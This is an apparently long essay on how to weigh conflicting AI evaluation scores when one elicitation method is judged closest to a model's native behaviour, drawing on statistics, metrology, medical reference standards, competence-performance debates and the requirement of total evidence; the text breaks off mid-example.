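# Weighing conflicting evaluation results when one method is judged closest to a system's native behaviour

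## Why one system gets several scores

Researchers who measure the same thing in different ways often get different results. This happens to biologists when they prepare the same bacteria for the microscope by different techniques, and to psychologists when they test what infants understand. It is also common in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), where the same model can solve twice as many of the same tasks after a change in the software around it. Researchers often respond by keeping the result from the method they judge to disturb the system least and discarding the other results. AI evaluation is a convenient place to start examining this response because testers choose nearly every part of the measurement and can list their choices.

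Suppose testers give a language model the same 100 programming tasks under three methods. It solves 35 under method A, 52 under method B and 70 under method C. Each method allows one attempt per task, and the same automatic checks decide whether it succeeded. The testers call method A the most natural. These numbers are invented, but gaps of this size occur. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of programming tasks with one piece of surrounding software and 34% with another.

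Such a score depends on the system, the set of tasks and the elicitation method, which is the whole procedure used to draw a measurable performance out of the system. Testers usually want the score as evidence of a capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions rather than what it usually does. Native behaviour is how the system works when the measurement does not disturb it, though the phrase has several senses that do not always agree. In the example, method A is the closest method, meaning the one its testers judge nearest to native behaviour, and B and C are its rivals. Results are discordant when they cannot all be accurate answers to the same question, so whether 35, 52 and 70 are discordant depends on what the testers were asking.

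### The parts of an elicitation method

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further to follow instructions and converse, which makes helpful replies more probable. Testers can measure the probability a model assigns to a word or sentence (direct probability measurement), or ask it a question about the sentence and score the answer (prompted judgement).

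Longer tasks need a harness as well as a prompt, the text that sets the task. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software that passes the model its observations, manages its memory, carries out its actions, and controls when it retries or stops. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model has no memory between steps except what the harness puts back into its input. Memory settings can therefore affect scores a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain on a set of puzzle games from keeping the model's earlier reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it.

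A token budget caps how much the model may write, and time limits constrain it similarly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and one harness stops any command after 30 seconds. For a given model and harness, the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. A moderate token cap would probably cut off more failing runs than successful ones, though a tight cap could stop both.

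The number of attempts also affects the score. A model with an even chance of solving a task on each independent try will solve it at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time, so its best-of-three score can be much higher than its average-of-three score. Changing the harness can also affect the two scores differently. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of agents on AI research work, changing the harness moved no model's best-of-three score by more than 0.035, but Kimi-K2.7-Code's average-of-three score was 0.055 higher in its own developer's harness than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

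The scoring rule can also change a system's score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes rules that compare an output with a reference answer from rules that judge qualities such as fluency without one. Rules also differ in whether they give partial credit. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which gives credit for completed parts of a task, found that the combinations of model and harness with the highest mean score were not always the ones that most often earned full credit. It also found that no harness was best for all ten models.

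Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model does. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its figures come from companies reporting on their own products. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

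Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, and its index ranges from 0.15 on web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on tasks that involve reproducing published research. The lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58. The 35-point spread in the constructed example is large by the standard of these studies, but not unprecedented.

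### Can chance explain the gaps?

Some scatter is inevitable, because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger population. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For method A this is √(0.35 × 0.65/100), or 4.8 percentage points. It is 5.0 points for B and 4.6 for C. The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which gives:

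| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 17 | 6.9 | 2.46 | 3 to 31 |
| C minus B | 18 | 6.8 | 2.66 | 5 to 31 |
| C minus A | 35 | 6.6 | 5.29 | 22 to 48 |

The usual threshold for the ratio in the fourth column is 1.96. Making three comparisons increases the chance that at least one gap passes by luck, and a standard correction for this raises the threshold to about 2.39. The ratios for all three gaps still exceed it.

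This calculation treats the three scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. When the tasks are the same, Miller recommends comparing results task by task, because this removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder for everyone. Suppose the system solved 30 tasks under both A and B, 5 under A alone and 22 under B alone. The gap is still 17 points, but its standard error falls to 4.9 and the ratio rises to about 3.5.

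*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models through four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. The largest change in one model's score was 0.267, or four tasks, while the noise from a single trial was about 0.133, or two tasks. The paper concluded that the noise and the harness effect were of the same order of magnitude, so a test this small can't reliably separate them. It presented the figures as estimates, without a significance test.

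Standard errors can also be too small when tasks are related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. If the 100 programming tasks came in similarly close groups, a gap of 17 points would be weak evidence about what to expect from new tasks. The gap would still be real on these 100 tasks, because only variation between runs could produce it there by chance, and the table's standard errors already allow for at least that much variation.

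### Bias, variance and artefacts

Variance is the scatter of a method's results from one run or sample to the next, and the calculation above covers only variance. Bias is a method's systematic error, which Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) define in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* as the difference between the estimated value and the true value. More tasks and more runs reduce the variance but not the bias. If method A deletes information that the model needs, running it on 10,000 tasks will give a very precise score that still underestimates what the model can do with that information.

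Reducing the random scatter between runs can change the expected score. Miller imagines a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. If the software samples answers according to those probabilities, the expected score is two thirds. If it always takes the more probable answer, the scatter disappears, but the expected score rises to three quarters, even though the model and the questions are the same.

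An artefact is a result produced by the measuring procedure rather than by the thing measured. Every score is influenced by the method, so the word has to mean more than that. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grading software used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with the agent's version of Node and the grader then crashed. Those failures don't measure the model's programming ability. They were also too rare to create a 17-point gap across the whole test, since three models on 642 tasks in those two harnesses make at least 3,852 trials.

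### Five ways to respond

Faced with 35, 52 and 70, the testers could do any of the following:

- Keep only the closest method. They report 35 and discard the other two results. OpenAI gives advice of this kind to people comparing models, recommending tests whose settings best match real use in its own products.
- Take the highest score. They report 70, on the ground that a model which solves a task under some method must be able to solve it, barring luck or a faulty grader.
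- Average the scores with weights. Equal weights give 52.3. A weight of 0.6 on method A and 0.2 on each of the others gives 45.4.
- Report each result under its own conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does this for a single model, with a separate score for each of two named harnesses.
- Find the cause of the gap and then decide. OpenAI also did this before giving its advice. Its researchers looked through the model's attempts at the puzzle games and noticed that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move.

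The choice depends partly on what the score is for. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends several harnesses when the model is the object of study. When testers are evaluating a product that combines a model with a particular harness, the harness can count as part of what they are measuring. A firm about to deploy the model exactly as method A runs it has good reason to care about the score of 35, even if the model would do better under another method.

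### What a reference method would add

In metrology, the science of measurement, the standard way to settle disagreements between methods is to use a reference measurement procedure. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines this as a procedure accepted as good enough to judge the systematic accuracy of other procedures for the same kind of quantity. For example, a laboratory can check a quick instrument against a slower reference procedure and correct the instrument's readings if they are too high.

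Medicine has a close equivalent, the clinical reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). The best available method can still be wrong fairly often, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that ignoring its errors can make a new test look better or worse than it is.

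If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and a reference test classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy correctly, it will flag 180 ill patients and 80 healthy ones. A new test that makes no mistakes will flag only the 180 ill patients among those 260, so a researcher who trusts the reference will conclude that the perfect test misses 31% of cases.

Medical researchers have several ways to work without a gold standard. They can correct for the reference test's errors if they know its error rates, combine several imperfect tests by a fixed rule, ask a panel of experts, or fit a statistical model that treats the disease as unobserved and estimates the accuracy of all the tests together. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise against giving a further test only to patients on whom two tests disagree, because this misses errors that the two tests share and so produces biased estimates.

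AI evaluation usually lacks an independent reference value. A single task often has one, such as whether a program passes its checks, but there is no such check when inferring a capability from the number of tasks solved. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because these constructs have no definite metric. Evaluators also lack an established set of procedures. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current approaches to measurement in AI risk assessment as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

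The nearest substitute is what *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls criterion validity, the agreement of a score with an outside criterion such as performance in real use. Criterion validity is useful, but real use also involves a harness and a budget, and a firm that deploys the model differently will have a different criterion.

JCGM's metrology entry *true quantity value* describes a true value as "in practice, unknowable", and notes that an incompletely detailed definition is consistent with a whole set of true values. "The number of these 100 tasks that the model can solve" is incomplete because it leaves out the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Once the testers specify these for each score, they have defined three different quantities, and 35, 52 and 70 may each be a fair estimate of one of them.

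Even if testers judge method A the most natural, they need separate evidence that its results are accurate for the question at hand before using it as a reference method. Without it, they risk the mistake in the medical example. In the task-by-task comparison above, 22 programs passed the automatic checks under method B for tasks that the model failed under method A. Testers who took A as their standard would have to count those 22 working programs as errors of method B.

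## What "closest to native behaviour" can mean

The testers who called method A the most natural could have meant at least five things. The method may come closest to the system's basic computation, to its training conditions, or to the conditions in which it is used. It may give the system the least outside help or interference. Or it may record what the system does spontaneously rather than on request. Which method is the most natural for a given system often depends on which of these standards is used.

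Suppose a developer trains a model to hold conversations and sells it as an English tutor for schoolchildren. Researchers want to know whether the model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", a pair of sentences that Hu and Levy (2023) used in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They could use any of four methods:

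- Compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences on their own.
- Ask the model which sentence is better, in the chat format that its developer used in training.
- Ask the same question inside the tutoring product, where the model also has the developer's hidden instructions and a grammar checker.
- Collect text that the model wrote on other subjects and count the agreement errors.

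### Computation, training and use

A method is closest to a system's basic computation when it measures the system's most basic output with the fewest added steps. For a language model, that output is the next-token probability, which Hu and Levy describe as the fundamental unit of the model's computation. This standard favours comparing the probabilities of the two sentences on their own.

The result is evidence about the information in the model's probabilities, but not always about what the model will write. If the model gives the correct sentence a probability of one in a billion and the incorrect one a probability of one in ten billion, it favours the correct sentence by ten to one but will almost never write either, so someone reading its free writing would probably never see the preference. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024)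 makes the general point that free writing can hide a difference in the probabilities.

A method is nearest to training when its inputs and required outputs most resemble those the developer trained the model on. For a base model, this again favours measuring probabilities directly, because the model was trained to predict text. The tutor is a post-trained model whose later training used conversations. The chat question is nearer to this later training, while the sentences on their own are nearer to the earlier text prediction, so a researcher who appeals to training has to say which stage they mean.

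A test close to training measures how well the model handles material it has practised, so it can overstate a general capability. For example, a shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, describe work by McCoy and colleagues in which a model could handle the shifts that are common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) but did much worse with others. A test limited to those three shifts would be very close to training and would overstate the model's ability with shift ciphers in general.

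An evaluation is close to use when it reproduces the inputs, tools and limits the system will have in practice. Psychologists call this ecological validity. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define it for models as similarity between the evaluation and deployment environments. For example, if a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain a large share of them.

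For the tutor, this standard favours the test inside the product, which is good evidence about the answers schoolchildren will get but can be poor evidence about the model by itself. If the product included a grammar checker that caught every error, the tutor would get a perfect score even if the model could not tell the two sentences apart. Choosing the test nearest to use can therefore conflict with choosing the one that gives the model the least help.

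### Help, interference and spontaneity

Sometimes "natural" means that the testers gave the model no help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's natural capability on a task as its performance when the tester supplies none of the earlier steps the task depends on, and its intrinsic capability as its performance when the tester supplies those steps correctly. For example, a model asked to price a new floor from a photograph of the plan will fail unaided if it misreads the dimensions, but may succeed once someone tells it the right ones. The unaided score is evidence about the whole sequence of steps, while the aided score is evidence about the pricing step.

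A test method that gives a model less help can also interfere with it more. The harness that OpenAI criticised in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games did little for the model, but it discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Testers could reasonably call it the least helpful method or the most intrusive one, so they need to say whether "closest to native behaviour" means adding no help or removing nothing the model normally has.

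A spontaneous result shows what a system does when nobody requests the behaviour. It is evidence of what the system usually does, but it can mislead about capability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that babies know about gravity and suggests that they drop their toys because of poor motor control.

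The puppet show was an artificial situation, but the staring was spontaneous because nobody asked for it. "Spontaneous" can therefore describe the situation, the response or both. A language model always needs some input, so its behaviour can be spontaneous only in the sense that the input did not ask for it. For the tutor, spontaneity conflicts with nearness to actual use, because schoolchildren will ask it about grammar directly.

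### Is the native interface probability or language?

Researchers disagree about which methods reach a language model most directly. Hu and Levy start from next-token probability, while Holtzman and Tan write in a NeurIPS position paper that prompting "probes the model in its native interface: language". They reason that developers designed and trained the model to turn language into language, so varying the wording of the input uses the channel that training optimised. They compare prompting to learning about an intelligent alien species by playing card games with it instead of dissecting it.

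Holtzman and Tan disagree with Hu and Levy less than it seems. Holtzman and Tan are defending prompting against researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain models through their internal components. They define prompting broadly, as giving a model natural language and observing the text it produces, its probabilities, or both, so Hu and Levy's direct measurements count as prompting. The claim about the native interface does not favour giving the model a sentence over asking it a question about that sentence, because both inputs are language.

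Direct measurement and prompting both use next-token probabilities, so nearness to the basic computation doesn't settle which is closer to native behaviour either. When Hu and Levy asked a model which of two sentences was better, they compared the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". The stronger argument for direct measurement is that it requires less of the model. A question about a sentence tests both whether the model's probabilities favour the correct sentence and whether the model can report this, so a wrong answer may come from a failure to report.

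The two papers do conflict over what testers can evaluate. Holtzman and Tan argue that a model by itself doesn't answer questions, and that only a model combined with a prompt and a rule for choosing words is a complete system. They count any improvement from a better prompt as a capability of the system that includes that prompt, much as engineers measure a program's speed on particular hardware. By this reasoning, the scores of 35, 52 and 70 belong to three different systems, and it makes little sense to ask which is native to the model alone.

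Hu and Levy want to learn about the model's underlying linguistic knowledge, and they treat some inputs as better than others for that purpose. But they point out that prompting is still useful for open-ended answers and for questions that would be hard to translate into a comparison of probabilities.

A method can also be close in a different sense, by resembling a human experiment. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes prompting as a relatively "proximal" link between models and people, because the model can follow the same instructions as human participants. Using the same instructions makes the answers easy to compare, but those instructions may not suit the model.

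### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. Firestone gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The same speaker may get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, because working memory is limited. By contrast, someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin because they lack competence in that language.

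Language models can fail in similar ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject understands that other people can be mistaken. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions.

Firestone uses the distinction to argue for "species-fair" comparisons between humans and machines. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, give people a machine's limitation, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns of visual noise that look meaningless to humans but that a vision system had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the machine's labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance. Choosing from a short list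 is an unnatural way to describe a picture, but it made the comparison fairer.

Using identical materials can make a comparison less fair. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy falls sharply once the piece shrinks below a critical size. Machines' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, which suggested that they recognised objects differently from people. But the researchers had selected those pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing machines, the machines' accuracy also fell sharply.

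Firestone treats a failure as stronger evidence of missing competence when it persists after researchers adjust the test to remove an irrelevant obstacle. For example, chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Under this approach, researchers have to identify the irrelevant obstacle in each case and favour the method that removes it, whether or not that method is the most natural.

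*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related problem that researchers may overlook people's slips when judging their competence but count every error against a model. If a model's errors come from limits on how it expresses what it has learned, it may be reasonable to discount some of them as well. If people's performance is closer to their competence than linguists usually assume, human errors under matched conditions should also count.

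Katzir (2023), whom Hu and Levy quote, denies that language models have a gap of this kind: "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy read this as an argument about computation. A model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the preceding text determine its next-token probabilities, and the model computes these every time it runs. A person who misreads a sentence may recover with more time, but Katzir argues that extra time and resources do not help a language model.

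This is plausible for a single next-token computation in an ordinary model. But a question about a sentence is a different input from the sentence itself, so a wrong answer to the question does not show that the model lacks the grammatical information. Writing out intermediate steps before answering can also help a model by giving it extra computation. Katzir could reply that these steps become part of a new input, but success with them would still show that the earlier failure did not prove that the model lacked the competence.

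Hu and Levy suggest that researchers who want to distinguish competence from performance in language models could treat competence as the information in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance as its behaviour when prompted. Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to privileging a particular method. It applies to knowledge that shows up as a difference between the probabilities of sentences, and it would be hard to find a pair of sentences that revealed whether a model could repair a large program. Researchers who define competence this way also cannot cite direct measurement's closeness to competence as independent evidence that it is the better method, because that closeness follows from the definition.

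### Capability under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin ask what it means for a model to have a capability. They identify the model with the mathematical function that scores possible next tokens. They treat the prompt, the harness, the rule for choosing among those tokens and the way software divides text into tokens as background conditions. They describe this boundary as largely a matter of convention, and they would treat a sufficiently complex harness as creating a new model.

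In their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". An output counts as a try if it is best explained as directed at the task; the word is not meant psychologically. Without this condition, coincidental successes would count. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply will be correct, but the model has not shown that it can add.

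Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test. A relevant change to the input should change the output, and an irrelevant change should not. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model that replies "57" to everything fails the first part. They acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the wording may be relevant, and some questions may require researchers to look inside the model.

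To evaluate a capability, researchers run many instances of the task under several sets of background conditions. They use a test chosen in advance to set aside outputs that do not count as tries, then check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. This protocol lets researchers discard individual outputs, but not all the results of an inconvenient method. Suppose 30 of the model's 65 failures under method A were empty replies. An empty reply stays the same when the task changes, so it does not count as a try. The score under method A would then be 35 out of 70, or 50%.

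If the model reliably succeeds under method C and its outputs pass the test, it has the capability despite its failures under method A, so A's results don't take priority just because A is more natural. C's higher score isn't enough on its own, because the model might have repeated memorised solutions. How closely a method matches actual use matters more when the question is about a particular deployment. Harding and Sharadin then hold fixed whatever the user cannot change, and they allow that a model that has only memorised answers may still have the narrower ability to succeed in a deployment where it never faces a new question.

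*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that scores 90% with one prompt and 20% with each of nine others averages 27%. If the baseline is 50%, the capability is not present by this definition, though it may be latent, meaning that suitable prompting can draw it out. Under Harding and Sharadin's account, the one good prompt could be enough for the model to count as having the capability. Neither definition favours native conditions, although researchers could favour them through their choice of prompts.

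### Conditions that hide competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They argue that a failed test does not always show a lack of competence, because an auxiliary factor, meaning something outside the competence being tested, may have lowered performance.

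A task can make demands beyond the ability being tested, which Hu and Frank distinguish from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while turning the sums into word problems makes it require something besides arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Hu and Frank that direct measurement is a more valid test of grammatical knowledge than asking a question, because keeping track of grammar is conceptually separate from making a judgement about it.

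It is often harder to say which demands are extra. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or exceed average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was rearranged, and took this as evidence against a general capability for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did poorly without a tool for running code. Giving the models such a tool makes the test better if counting is an extra demand, but if counting is part of the capability being tested, the tool does that part for them.

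A limit on computation can also hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before predicting a word. It was given a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, and had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than the correct answer, "glow sticks". After more repetitions, "glow sticks" had the higher probability. The result depended on the number of repetitions even though the probabilities were measured directly.

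The third factor is interference inside the model. Networks trained on modular (clock) arithmetic can learn a general procedure while memorised answers still spoil their results on new problems. Testers who added and removed nothing would still underestimate what such a network had learned. Millière and Rathkopf therefore favour direct measurement for grammar and extra computation for some reasoning tasks, and treat neither as generally more native.

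### Testing a claim of closeness

Researchers who call a method the closest can start by naming the sense they mean. They can then name an observation that would show the method is not close in that sense, and look for it without using the disputed score:

| Sense | Observation that would count against the method | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Basic computation | The score depends on steps that the model does not ordinarily carry out | Measurement code and model design |
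| Training | The named stage of training contained few inputs of this kind | Training records or samples of the data |
| Use | Users have different prompts, tools or limits | Product settings and usage records |
| Least help or interference | The procedure supplies part of the answer or removes information the model had | Full inputs at every step |
| Spontaneous behaviour | The input requests or suggests the behaviour | Prompts and preceding conversation |

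The check can count against a method that sounds direct. Flan-T5, one of the model families in Hu and Levy's study, learned in its first stage of training to fill in missing stretches of text. To score a whole sentence, Hu and Levy had to hide each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the hidden words. This score may be a reasonable measure of grammatical knowledge, but calculating it is further from the model's ordinary computation than reading off a single next-token probability.

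The check has to exclude the disputed score to avoid a circular argument. If researchers judge a method to be close because its score looks right, they cannot then use its closeness to support the score. The same problem affects auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as genuine only if it lowers performance, but a lower score under one method is what researchers are trying to explain.

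They recommend looking inside the model for more direct evidence that an auxiliary factor caused the failure. This evidence can also mislead, because the information researchers extract from a network sometimes contributes little to how the network works. It helps to choose the observation in advance, as Harding and Sharadin do with their test for trying.

Testers who call method A natural because it interferes least should check this by reading everything the model received at each step. If the harness deleted reasoning that the model needed later, method A fails the check, regardless of how many tasks the model solved.

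## The argument for discarding the other results

Suppose method A passes that check: the testers read everything the model received and find that the harness added nothing and removed nothing. They now want to report A's score of 35 and discard the 52 and the 70 from methods B and C. Their reasoning, written out in full, has four premises, in which M stands for the closest method:

1. The question is what the system natively does.
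2. Method M is closest to that.
3. Where rival methods disagree with M, the rivals produce the disagreement.
4. Results produced in this way tell us nothing more about the question.

They conclude that only M's results should count.

### Why the conclusion needs all four premises

Without the first premise, the testers could be trying to measure something else, such as the most the model can do. If method C's grader is sound, a score of 70 under C would then be better evidence than a score of 35 under method A, regardless of which method is more natural.

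Without the second, the same argument would work equally well for B or C. The premise is also only a comparison. If all three harnesses deleted most of the model's reasoning, one would still be closest to native behaviour, but its score could be badly wrong.

The testers need the third premise because a natural method can still have faults. For example, Method A might leave the model undisturbed but use a grader that rejects working programs. It would then interfere least with the model and also cause the gap.

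The fourth premise does not follow from the third, although it seems to, which makes it easy to overlook. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high never gives the right temperature, but its user can still tell that Tuesday was warmer than Monday, even without knowing about the fault. A user who does know can subtract three degrees.

The third premise also covers only the disagreements. In the task-by-task comparison, methods A and B gave the same verdict on 73 tasks (30 solved under both and 43 under neither) and different verdicts on 27. Even if B's faults caused all 27 disagreements, its results on the other 73 tasks are some evidence that A's verdicts there were not flukes. Testers who discard everything from B need a reason to think that its faults also spoiled those results.

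### The case for discarding

The best reason to discard another method's results is that nobody knows how large its errors are. In *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024) call a disagreement persistent if it does not fade as researchers correct mistakes and collect more data. They argue that bias is the most plausible explanation of a persistent disagreement, and that averaging biased studies does not remove the bias.

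Suppose the model natively solves 35% of tasks, which method A measures correctly, while methods B and C give it outside help that raises its score by 17 and 35 percentage points. The average of the three scores is then about 17 points too high, however many tasks the testers run. They could correct the average if they knew how much the help added to each score, but otherwise they would have to guess.

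Averaging can also mix answers to different questions. Maziarz's *Conflicting results and statistical malleability* discusses two clinical trials of vitamin E that seemed to conflict. One trial gave 400 units a day and the other 800, and one measured fatal heart attacks while the other measured non-fatal ones. An average of their results would describe a dose and an outcome that neither trial studied.

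A third reason is that researchers who are free to choose among methods can choose the result they want. Maziarz describes an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 61 analysts in 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. These analysts had no incentive to find any particular answer. Simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt suggest that when researchers do have an incentive, and try alternative analyses until something looks significant, the rate of false positives easily rises to about 30%, compared with the usual target of 5%.

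The same freedom exists in AI evaluation. A developer could advertise the score of 70 and a competitor could quote the 35. If everyone had agreed beforehand to count only method M, neither could choose the score that suited it.

But that is a reason to fix some rule in advance, and a rule to publish the results of every method would remove the same freedom. A rule to use the closest method may not remove it, because testers who have already seen the scores can choose whichever sense of "native" favours the score they like. The other two reasons are stronger, but they are mainly reasons not to average the scores, and testers who don't average 35, 52 and 70 can still learn something from the 52 and the 70.

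### The requirement of total evidence

The most general objection to discarding results is the requirement of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz states it as the rule that people should base their degrees of belief on all the evidence they have.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives an example from the logician. Someone draws a card from a pack of 52 and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or about 23%. You then notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, so the probability becomes 20%. Each figure is correct given the evidence it is based on, but nearly everyone would rather use the second to bet.

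It is surprisingly hard to say why. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the problem in 1957, and the statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that addresses it. Good considered someone who has to choose an act and can first make a free observation. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of hypothesis Hᵢ, let uᵢⱼ be the value of act j if Hᵢ is true, and let Eₖ be one possible result of the observation. The expected values are:

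- Acting without the observation: maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- Observing first and then acting: Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The two lines differ only in where the choice of act comes. On the first line, the person picks one act for all possible results, while on the second they pick the best act for each result. Choosing after each result can't be worse, because they could still pick the same act every time.

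Suppose a firm will gain 10 if it deploys a model that can do a job and lose 10 if it deploys one that can't. After seeing method A's results, the firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the model can do the job. Deploying it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the firm doesn't deploy it and gets 0.

The firm also has the result of a test under method B, which passes 80% of capable models and 30% of incapable ones, regardless of their results under A. The chance of a pass is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. After a pass, the probability that the model is capable rises to 64%, and deploying it is worth 2.8. After a fail, the probability drops to 16%, and the firm again does nothing. Looking at B's result is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4 on average, even with its false passes.

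The observation has no value to the firm if the firm would make the same choice whatever the result. Good also assumed that making an observation requires almost no resources. *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence* objects to Carnap that many statistical procedures used in practice leave out some evidence because using all of it would be too unwieldy. This is a weak reason for leaving out methods B and C when the testers have already run them, since reading two more scores takes almost no effort. It is a stronger reason when interpreting the scores would take the testers weeks.

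A more serious limitation is that Good's calculation uses the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose 90% of models pass the test under method B, whether or not they are capable, but the firm still believes the figures of 80% and 30%. It will deploy the model after every pass, even though the chance that the model is capable is still 40%. Its average result will be 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, so it would have done better to ignore B. The argument from errors of unknown size is therefore effective against people who trust a rival method too much, but less effective against people who already give it less weight because it might be worthless.

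The requirement of total evidence allows testers to give a rival method's result no weight if, once they know M's result, the rival's result is equally likely whichever answer to the question is true. The fourth premise amounts to saying that this condition holds, which is a much stronger claim than that the rival makes mistakes. In the first version of the example, method B makes many mistakes and is still worth consulting.

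### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a different problem that makes the second and third premises harder to defend. To know whether an experiment has worked, researchers often need to know what result it should give. But when they are studying something new, that result is what they are trying to find out. They may end up trusting the method because it gave a result they think is correct, while their only reason for thinking so is that the method produced it. Collins called this the experimenters' regress.

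His best-known example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny disturbances predicted by the general theory of relativity. As Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recount, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected them with a heavy aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. The vibrations he was looking for were smaller than an atomic nucleus, and heat alone made the bar vibrate. Weber therefore counted the spikes that appeared in two bars at the same time, and found many more than he would have expected by chance.

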